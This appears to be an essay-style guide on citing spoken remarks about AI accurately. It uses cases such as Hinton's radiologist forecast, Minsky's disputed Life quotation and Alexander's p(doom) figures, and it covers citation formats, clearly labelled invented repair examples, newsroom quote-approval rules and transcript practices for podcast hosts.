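At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. The remark became a standard example of a failed AI forecast, but people who cite it usually leave out that he said it might take ten years.

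Steve Lohr of the New York Times asked Hinton about the remark in 2025, for *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*. Hinton replied by email that he had spoken too broadly and hadn't made clear that he was talking only about analysing images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

In his reply, he admitted that he was wrong about the timing, which a writer can simply report. He also claimed, in his point about images, that people had misunderstood him, and the recording supports only part of that claim. Comparing software with radiologists does suggest that he meant reading scans, the part of the job that a neural network could learn from examples. But radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and carry out procedures, so advice to stop training them makes sense only if software can replace most of the job, or if hospitals will need far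 fewer people to do the rest.

His later explanation therefore shouldn't replace the original words. A fair citation includes the advice, both time limits and the 2025 email. It is also fairer to cite the case as a forecast that was too broad and too early than as proof that AI can't read scans, because neither the failed forecast nor the email shows that.

### Minsky and *Life* magazine

On 20 November 1970 *Life* published Brad Darrach's article *Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person*, which quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. People have used the quotation ever since to show how wrong AI researchers can be. More than 25 years later, in an interview for the book *HAL's Legacy*, Minsky said the quotation was made up.

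There is no known recording, so nobody can check the wording. Darrach wrote that he had asked other researchers about Minsky's timetable, and that many thought it somewhat optimistic and suggested 15 years. If he did ask them, he believed at the time that Minsky had given him a timetable. But Minsky had a strong reason to disown a forecast that had failed publicly.

Minsky's 1967 textbook, *Computation*, gives his denial some support. In it, he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. That was also too optimistic, but a generation is several times longer than three to eight years. He could have been bolder with a journalist than in a textbook, so this doesn't settle the matter.

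A writer can say that *Life* attributed the forecast to Minsky in 1970 and that he later denied making it. If the point is only that early researchers were overconfident, the 1967 sentence is better to quote, because Minsky certainly wrote it.

### When the dispute is still going on

Writers sometimes have to cite a remark while people are still arguing about it. Suppose a newspaper reports that several employees of an AI company want it to stop running safety tests. The article also quotes old interviews in which the chief executive called some tests a waste of time.

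She replies that she has never opposed testing, and that she was talking about two outdated tests. The newspaper stands by its report.

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. The chief executive may not want what some of her employees want, so her denial doesn't refute the report about them. The report also doesn't show that she agrees with them.

She is claiming that her own remarks were misunderstood. She could have said what the newspaper quoted and still favour testing in general. To judge her claim, a reader would have to find each remark in its original recording and check which tests she was discussing. The newspaper stands by the article, which shows that its editors are confident in it but is not evidence of what she meant.

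Until somebody does that work, a writer should state separately that the newspaper reported a view held by some employees, that it linked the chief executive's earlier remarks to the subject, and that she rejected that reading. "The company wants to abandon safety tests" and "The newspaper misquoted her" both go further than the words on record. The writer should also date the account, since either side may publish more.

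### Alexander's list of opinions

Alexander's "My AI Opinions", the reference page on Astral Codex Ten, is a correction that covers many remarks at once.

Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, but his new list gives slower dates. In a footnote, he denies that he has changed his mind and supplies phrases that readers can search for in his earlier statements. In one of these, he had given only about a 20 per cent chance of events moving as fast as in the scenario. Because readers can check this denial, it is much stronger than a bare "I never believed that".

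The page shows how an unchanged number can conceal new reasoning. Alexander had put his p(doom) at 20 per cent before he considered a pause in AI development realistic. He now gives a 40 per cent chance to a well-designed pause agreed by the United States and China. If a pause removed all the risk, his estimate would fall to 12 per cent:

0.6 × 20 = 12

He kept it at 20. He thinks a pause is more likely in worlds that were safer anyway, and that it would mostly delay the danger. His unrounded figures are a few points above 20 without a pause and a few points below it once he allows for one, but he rounds both to 20 because numbers like 18 annoy people. He admits he may be too attached to 20.

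Even on this page, a careless reader could pick the wrong figure. Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance that the first AIs too powerful for people to stop would want to eliminate humanity, but only if companies did no more for safety than normal business incentives encourage. With their current efforts, he says 20 per cent. He then gives a further 30 per cent chance, if those AIs don't eliminate humanity, that its potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. Treating wanting to eliminate people as the same thing as doing it, the two together come to 44 per cent:

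20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44

A compiler could therefore find 20, 44 or 50 per cent on one page, and would have to copy the number together with the event and condition it refers to.

Alexander also amended his account of other people's views. He had written that Epoch AI, a research group, expected slow progress mostly because new technology takes a long time to spread. When someone from Epoch objected, Alexander noted the objection in brackets beside the claim and promised to look into it. But an author can edit such a page without leaving a note, so anyone who cites it should give the date they read it and save a copy.

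### Do corrections reach the people who repeat the original?

The best numbers on how often people cite a claim without mentioning its correction come from retracted scientific papers. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice to warn readers not to rely on the paper, but other researchers still cite it. Budd, Sievert and Schultz (1998), in *Phenomena of Retraction*, found 2,034 citations to 235 medical articles after their retraction. They read 299 of these citations, and only 19, about 6 per cent, mentioned the retraction.

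Hsiao and Schneider (2021) had similar results on a much larger scale in *Continued Use of Retracted Papers*. Of the 13,252 passages they collected that cited biomedical papers after retraction, 722 (5.4 per cent) acknowledged the retraction. The similar results suggest that putting journals online didn't solve the problem. The studies used different methods, so the small difference between them isn't evidence of a decline.

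These figures don't show that retractions reach only one researcher in twenty, because someone who learns of a retraction will usually drop the citation and so won't appear in the count. Some of the authors had also finished writing before the notice came out.

The rates are hard to apply to spoken remarks because correcting a remark differs from retracting a paper. A retraction withdraws the whole paper, while a clarification leaves the remark usable, so a writer who never saw Sutskever's post could still describe his view correctly. Databases attach retraction notices to papers, but no similar system links a podcast to a later post on X. But a blogger or news site can add an update within hours, as Willison and The Decoder's editor did.

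Corrections seem to spread best in the first few days, while the people who repeated the remark are still following the story. Someone who finds the recording a year later is less likely to see the correction, and Christiano's explanation took more than three years to reach Wikipedia's table. The simplest remedy would be for shows to link to a guest's follow-up above the transcript on the episode page, where anyone checking the quotation would see it.

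## How to write the citation

Unless the citation records these steps, readers won't know that the writer found the recording, listened to what surrounds the passage and looked for corrections. Most of this fits into one sentence and a note.

### Whether to cite, quote or ask

A spoken remark is worth citing when it matters who said it, or when nobody has written the point down. Some arguments don't need the remark, because a paper demonstrates the point or the speaker has also made it in writing, which is usually easier to check.

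Other remarks are too unclear to use. The Associated Press's *Telling the Story* says reporters should drop a quotation if its meaning is too murky to paraphrase accurately. Pichai's sentence about the "underlying risk" would be too murky for anyone who had read both transcripts but hadn't listened to the recording.

Quoting is best when readers might dispute the wording, or when a hedge or an unusual word matters. Paraphrasing is better when the speaker needed several attempts to make the point, since the exact words would be hard to follow and a tidied version wouldn't be what they said. AP forbids its reporters to correct a speaker's grammar inside quotation marks, but lets them paraphrase. The Online News Association's *Quotations*, an ethics guide for journalists, similarly suggests paraphrasing or choosing another quotation if the first needs a lot of editing. When a speaker gives a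 probability, it often works well to paraphrase the event and the condition and quote only the number with its hedge.

Writers should cite the recording if they listened to the passage, and the transcript if they only read it. Linking to both helps, since readers can search a transcript in seconds.

A one-line reply from the speaker can settle what an ambiguous word meant and whether they still hold the view. But asking takes time, and a speaker who regrets a remark may interpret it more charitably than the recording supports. Contacting them is worthwhile when the argument depends on an unclear passage, or when the remark was private and the writer needs consent. It's usually unnecessary for a clear remark on a public recording. If the remark was public, it's better to ask "What did you mean by 'doom'?" than "May I use this?", which offers the speaker a veto. The reply is a new statement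 with its own date, so a writer should report it separately from the original remark.

### What to include

A full citation of speech has seven parts:

- **The speaker and their role at the time.** Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in 2026, so "OpenAI board member Paul Christiano said in 2023" would mislead readers about his position when he spoke.
- **The date of the speech.** If only the publication date is available, write "published" before it.
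- **The occasion and the host.** The host's name matters because the host's question often defines the event.
- **The time at which the question begins.** Say which version it belongs to, since the audio and video of an episode can be minutes apart, as they were for Pichai's interview.
- **The version of the text.** It may be an automatic transcript, the show's edited one, one that the guest revised, or the writer's own.
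- **Whether the writer checked the audio.** "Not checked against the recording" is useful to readers too, because it tells them what remains to be done.
- **Any correction, with its date.** If there doesn't seem to be one, give the date of the search.

An invented example has all seven:

> Mara Lind, then a university researcher, interviewed by Tom Aske on the podcast *Low Tide*. Recorded 4 March 2024, published 19 March. Video, from 41:07. Quoted from the show's edited transcript and checked against the audio. No correction found as of 1 June 2024.

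A passing mention needs only the speaker, the show and the year. The next thing to add is a timestamp, since it can save a reader an hour of listening.

### APA, Chicago and MLA

Many journals and universities require one of three citation styles, named after the American Psychological Association (APA), the *Chicago Manual of Style* and the Modern Language Association (MLA). The styles differ most in whose name comes first:

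| Source | APA | Chicago | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast episode | Host | Host | Usually the host |
| Published interview | Usually the interviewer | Person interviewed | Person interviewed |
| Online video | Whoever uploaded it | Person interviewed, if it is a broadcast interview | Whoever created it, then the uploader |
| Private conversation | Speaker, in the text only | Speaker, in the text or a note | Speaker, with the interviewer and date |

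APA is the least helpful style for someone looking for a guest's words. Scribbr's *How to Cite an Interview in APA Style* notes that the person interviewed appears in neither the citation nor the reference list, so it advises writers to make clear in the sentence who spoke. APSU's *APA 7th Podcasts Handout* lists the host as the author. In an example from University College Dublin's *APA Style Guide*, the guest's name appears in the reference only because it is part of the episode title. For videos, Lone Star College's *APA Style (7th ed.)* treats the uploader as the author, even if someone else made the video. A repost of Hinton's CBS interview would therefore be listed under the account that reposted it.

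Chicago style has separate formats for interviews and podcasts. The APSU Writing Center's *Chicago Style 18th Edition* lists an interview under the person interviewed and a podcast under its host. An interview on a podcast fits both formats, so the writer has to choose one. Marist's *How do I cite an interview in Chicago Style?* lists a television interview on YouTube under the person interviewed.

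MLA also treats the person interviewed as the author, according to Monash University's guide, while Scribbr's *How to Cite a Podcast in MLA* lists podcasts under their hosts. If one person made a video and another posted it, Centennial College's *MLA Style* starts the entry with the maker and names the poster later.

Citing a conversation under one person's name can misattribute what the other person said. In APA, a sentence about Pichai's optimism on Fridman's show would end with "(Fridman, 2025)". In Chicago's interview format, Fridman's own estimate of 10 per cent would end with "(Pichai 2025)", which repeats the mistake in the EA Forum post. Switching styles only changes which speaker's words may be misattributed. University of Melbourne's *Podcast*, a guide to Chicago style, recommends naming both host and guest in the text, but in its example the two "discuss" a subject together. For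 a probability, the writer has to state which of them gave the number.

The styles also differ on timestamps. APA recommends a pointer to the relevant part of a source but doesn't require one, according to Tilburg University's *Specific parts*. Both Tilburg and Lone Star College call for the start time of a direct quotation from a recording. But readers need the time even more for a paraphrase, because they can't search a transcript for words the speaker didn't use. Federation University's *Cite sound and video in MLA* gives times for both quotations and paraphrases, with a range for a paraphrase. Chicago makes the time optional, at least for audiobooks, according to Federation University's *Cite sound and video in Chicago*.

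The time in the APSU Writing Center's sample Chicago note for a radio interview could confuse readers. The note gives "37:58" where the template has "time", and the reference list entry gives the same figure where the template has "duration". The figure is presumably the length of the interview, so a reader who went to 37:58 to find a quotation would reach the end of the recording. Giving the quotation's start time, as in "from 12:10", avoids the confusion.

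For private conversations, Victoria University's *APA 7th Referencing* advises citing the speaker only in the text, because readers can't retrieve the source, and giving as exact a date as possible. College of DuPage's *Chicago / Turabian* usually cites unpublished interviews in the text or a note, not in the bibliography, and Spartanburg Community College's *MLA Guide* gives a short entry with both people's names and the date. University of Huddersfield's *APA 7th Referencing Guide* adds that students should cite a personal interview only if the person agreed to it. These formats suit remarks made to the writer. If a writer learned of a remark from someone else's notes, the source is the notes, and "personal communication" would wrongly suggest that the writer was there.

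The templates for published interviews in these guides have no place for the speaker's role, the kind of editing, whether the writer listened to the recording, or any later correction. An APA example from Hutchison, a librarian at Walsh University, has the label "Podcast transcript", and Valencia College's *MLA Citation Audio/Radio Broadcast* (2017) labels an entry "Transcript". Neither label shows whether the text is raw software output or a version the guest approved. The date given is normally the publication date, although Melbourne's guide allows writers to add the date and place of recording. Simon Fraser University's *Citing audiovisual materials (film, television, and online video)* also recommends an access date, because links to recordings are especially likely to change or stop working.

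Writers can fill in the required format and add any details it has no place for in a note or in the sentence itself. Editors are unlikely to object to a phrase such as "from the show's edited transcript".

### Choosing the words

A citation should keep hedges and conditions with the claim they belong to. Elliot's *Misquoting is conceptually similar to deadnaming* gives the example of someone who says "I do not think John is great" and is quoted as saying "John is great". Every quoted word is correct, so comparing the quotation with the transcript word by word won't reveal the problem. Dropping "if nobody slows down" after a percentage misrepresents the speaker in the same way but is harder to notice.

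A citation should include the question whenever the answer depends on it. A simple test is to read the quotation by itself and look for an "it", a "that" or a "then" with nothing to refer to. Hinton's "it's not inconceivable", for example, doesn't show what "it" is. The question can usually go into a clause, as in "asked about the chances of AI wiping out humanity, Hinton said".

Ellipses belong only where the missing words don't affect the claim. AP wants them to be rare, and Writing Explained's *AP Style Quotations in the News* advises extreme caution even when an ellipsis removes only a slip of the tongue. The Online News Association gives the example of a president who says, "I will go to war … but only if necessary." The ellipsis is harmless there, but a reporter who ended the quote after "war" would reverse the point without using an ellipsis. An ellipsis should never separate a number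 from its condition or splice together two answers that had a question between them.

Square brackets are useful for supplying a surname or explaining an abbreviation, but they shouldn't supply the event in a probability estimate. If a guest says "I'd put it at twenty per cent" after a discussion of several dangers, writing "I'd put [extinction] at twenty per cent" presents the writer's guess as part of the quotation. It is better to explain outside the quotation marks what "it" probably meant, and why.

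If the host supplied a number and the guest said "yeah", as Leike did, the citation should say that the guest agreed with the number, not that the guest gave it. "Right" and "mm-hm" often mean only that someone is listening, so if the guest said nothing else, the writer has no estimate to cite.

Use the past tense and a date, as in "said in 2023", and use "believes" only for views the speaker has recently confirmed. "Said" is neutral, whereas "admitted" implies that the claim is true and that the speaker was reluctant to make it, and "warned" implies that the speaker meant to alarm people. If a laugh or a smile affected the meaning, describe it, as AP recommends.

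### Four repairs

The speakers and their remarks in this table are invented.

| Kind | On the recording | Faulty citation | Repaired citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Host: "Say someone builds superintelligence by 2035. What are the odds we lose control of it?" Lind: "I don't know. Thirty per cent? Ask me tomorrow." | Lind believes there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. | Asked in March 2024 how likely people were to lose control of superintelligence if someone built it by 2035, Lind said, "I don't know. Thirty per cent?" and told the host to ask again the next day. |
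| Forecast | Host: "So AI will be doing all your research by 2028?" Osei: "Yeah, could be. I'd want to see it finish one project without me first." | Osei predicts that AI will do all alignment research by 2028. | When an interviewer suggested in 2025 that AI would be doing all of Osei's research by 2028, he answered, "Yeah, could be", but said he would first want to see it finish one project without him. |
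| Technical claim | Varga: "On the small models we tried, it flagged nearly every false answer. We haven't run it on anything big." | Lie detectors for AI work (Varga 2025). | In a talk in May 2025, Varga said her team's detector had flagged nearly every false answer from the small models they tried. She added that they hadn't run it on large ones. |
| Paraphrase | Ito: "I'd be nervous about any lab that got rid of its safety team. I'm not saying anyone has." | Ito warned that labs are "abandoning safety". | Ito said in an August 2026 interview that she would be nervous about any lab that got rid of its safety team, but that she wasn't accusing anyone of doing so. |

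The faulty version of Lind's answer gets little right except the number. It omits the condition and the date by which someone builds superintelligence, replaces loss of control with extinction, and turns a guess into a belief. In Osei's case, the interviewer supplied the date, and the writer also extended "your research" to the whole field.

Other people can test Varga's claim. If her team later publishes its results, the paper should replace the talk as the source for how well the detector works. The talk would still be worth citing for anything the paper leaves out, such as the lack of tests on large models.

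The faulty version of Ito's remark puts quotation marks around words she never used. Removing the quotation marks wouldn't correct it, because she had expressly declined to make the accusation.

The repaired citations are two to five times as long as the faulty ones, which is a drawback in a crowded paragraph. A writer without room for Lind's condition can leave out her number too and still be accurate: "In 2024 Lind thought people might lose control of superintelligence."

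### Norms on forums and in newsrooms

The forums where much of this writing appears have general honesty norms but few rules about quotation. Under the EA Forum's guide, authors must not mislead people and should communicate their uncertainty. They must also disclose when AI wrote more than 10 per cent of a post, but one invented quotation would fall far below that threshold. Elliot proposed that the forum treat deliberate misquoting as seriously as deliberately using a transgender person's former name, because both take away a choice that belongs to the other person. Some readers may find the comparison overdrawn, but the practical part of the proposal is easier to accept. Authors would copy and paste quotations, correct mistakes without arguing, and not put quotation marks around a paraphrase.

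The LessWrong post *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* includes a guideline to distinguish what someone said from what it sounds like or implies. Following it would have prevented several errors in reports of what Hinton and Pichai said. But one user, Duncan, wrote the guidelines, and a commenter objected that newcomers would mistake them for site rules.

Newsrooms have firmer rules, especially about quote approval, the practice of letting a source review, change or veto quotations before publication. It became a public controversy in July 2012, when the New York Times reported that it was standard in Barack Obama's re-election campaign and common throughout Washington. That month, according to Poynter (2012), the National Journal and the newspaper group McClatchy banned their reporters from submitting quotations for editing. WFAE (2012) reported that the Times introduced its own ban on 20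 September.

Under a memo reproduced by Poynter, Times reporters had to say no if a source demanded, as a condition of an interview, that the source or a press aide approve the quotations afterwards. They could still go back to an anonymous source and ask to put more of the conversation on the record, provided that the newspaper initiated the request and nobody edited the words. Practice elsewhere varied. The Huffington Post let sources edit quotations in some cases. In a poll of Poynter's readers, 202 of about 320 respondents (63 per cent) said they never let sources review quotations, but a poll that small is weak evidence of what journalists in general did.

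AP reporters may choose to check a quotation with an interviewee, but interviewees can't review or edit their quotations before publication, as Kent explains in *What to expect when you're interviewed by AP*. Someone citing a podcast can likewise ask the guest whether a number is right and still decide for themselves what to print.

Some podcasts let guests revise their transcripts. A printed quotation looks the same whether or not the guest revised it, so the citation has to mention the guest's revisions if the show discloses them.

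### How much weight an unrehearsed remark deserves

One view is that only considered written statements should represent what a researcher thinks. An author can define the event, compare drafts and remove a number they can't defend, while a guest has to answer within seconds. Christiano warned that his answer might change from day to day, so quoting one answer as his position gives a passing mood too much weight. Elliot's argument about choosing one's own words also lends some support to this view, although it concerns misquotation rather than the choice between speech and writing.

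The opposing view is that unrehearsed speech is often the only evidence, and is sometimes franker than prepared text. Few papers include their authors' p(doom), and a rule against citing interviews would have excluded Hinton's explanation to METR of why he didn't usually give his own, higher estimate. A prepared statement may also reflect what an employer will tolerate. In a column quoted in Press Gazette's *New York Times bans ‘quote approval’* (2012), the media critic David Carr complained that interviews with business sources, after preconditions and approvals, produced something that "isn't exactly news and isn't exactly a news release". His complaint applies better to the heads of AI companies, who have press staff, than to an academic on a specialist podcast.

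Frankness is hard to prove. People who already suspect that a company is hiding its fears may hear an alarming joke as a slip and a reassuring answer as public relations. If they read every remark that way, nothing the speaker says can count against their suspicion. An alarming remark needs the same support as a reassuring one, such as a similar statement elsewhere or a reason to think the speaker had been holding back.

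How long a speaker had to prepare, and whether they could revise, is a better guide to how considered a remark is than whether it was spoken or written. The two sides also tend to assume that writing is considered and speech isn't, but guests on 80,000 Hours can see questions in advance and cut answers afterwards, so their published interviews may be more considered than a post on X. Legg gave his loose estimate, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", in writing.

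A considered statement should outweigh an offhand one as evidence of what a researcher believes, if both concern the same question and date from about the same time. A recent interview may still be better evidence than an old essay. The recording is the evidence for what someone told a particular audience, and nothing the speaker writes later can replace it. A writer who has only an offhand remark can cite it and say that it was offhand. If a remark and an essay conflict, readers should see both, with their dates.

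### What hosts can do

Hosts have the recording and know how they edited it, so they can quickly answer questions that might take an outsider an afternoon. The simplest step is to keep each transcript at a permanent address, with speakers' names and with times that match a named version of the episode. A short note at the top can give the recording date, whether software or a person produced the text, whether the guest could revise it, and whether the producers moved or cut any sections. AP doesn't let its staff make cuts inside a newsmaker's soundbite, and requires a manager's permission even to shorten a long pause. Those rules would be too strict for a three-hour conversation, but a host can still mark the larger cuts in the transcript.

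When a transcript changes, the page should show what changed and when. An invented entry might read: "12 March 2026: at 41:07, 'fifty' corrected to 'fifteen' after a listener's report." Keeping the old word in the note helps people who search the page for the wrong quotation. Corrections of the transcript need a different label from changes requested by the guest, because readers rely on the host to tell them whether the guest actually said "fifteen" or later wished she had.

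When guests have second thoughts, it is best to add them beside the original words, with a date. A host could let guests suggest edits for a few weeks, as the Scottish Parliament does, and then add notes without changing the text. The host can link to any public clarification both above the transcript and next to the passage, since many readers arrive from a search and never see the top of the page.

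Shows also need a way for people to report mistakes. AP (2024) instructs its staff to take any question about their work seriously, and Kent tells interviewees who think AP has misrepresented them to contact the reporter or editor. A podcast can similarly put an email address on every transcript page. Someone running a show alone in their spare time may not have time to log every punctuation fix, but should at least log changes to numbers, names, speaker labels and the word "not".
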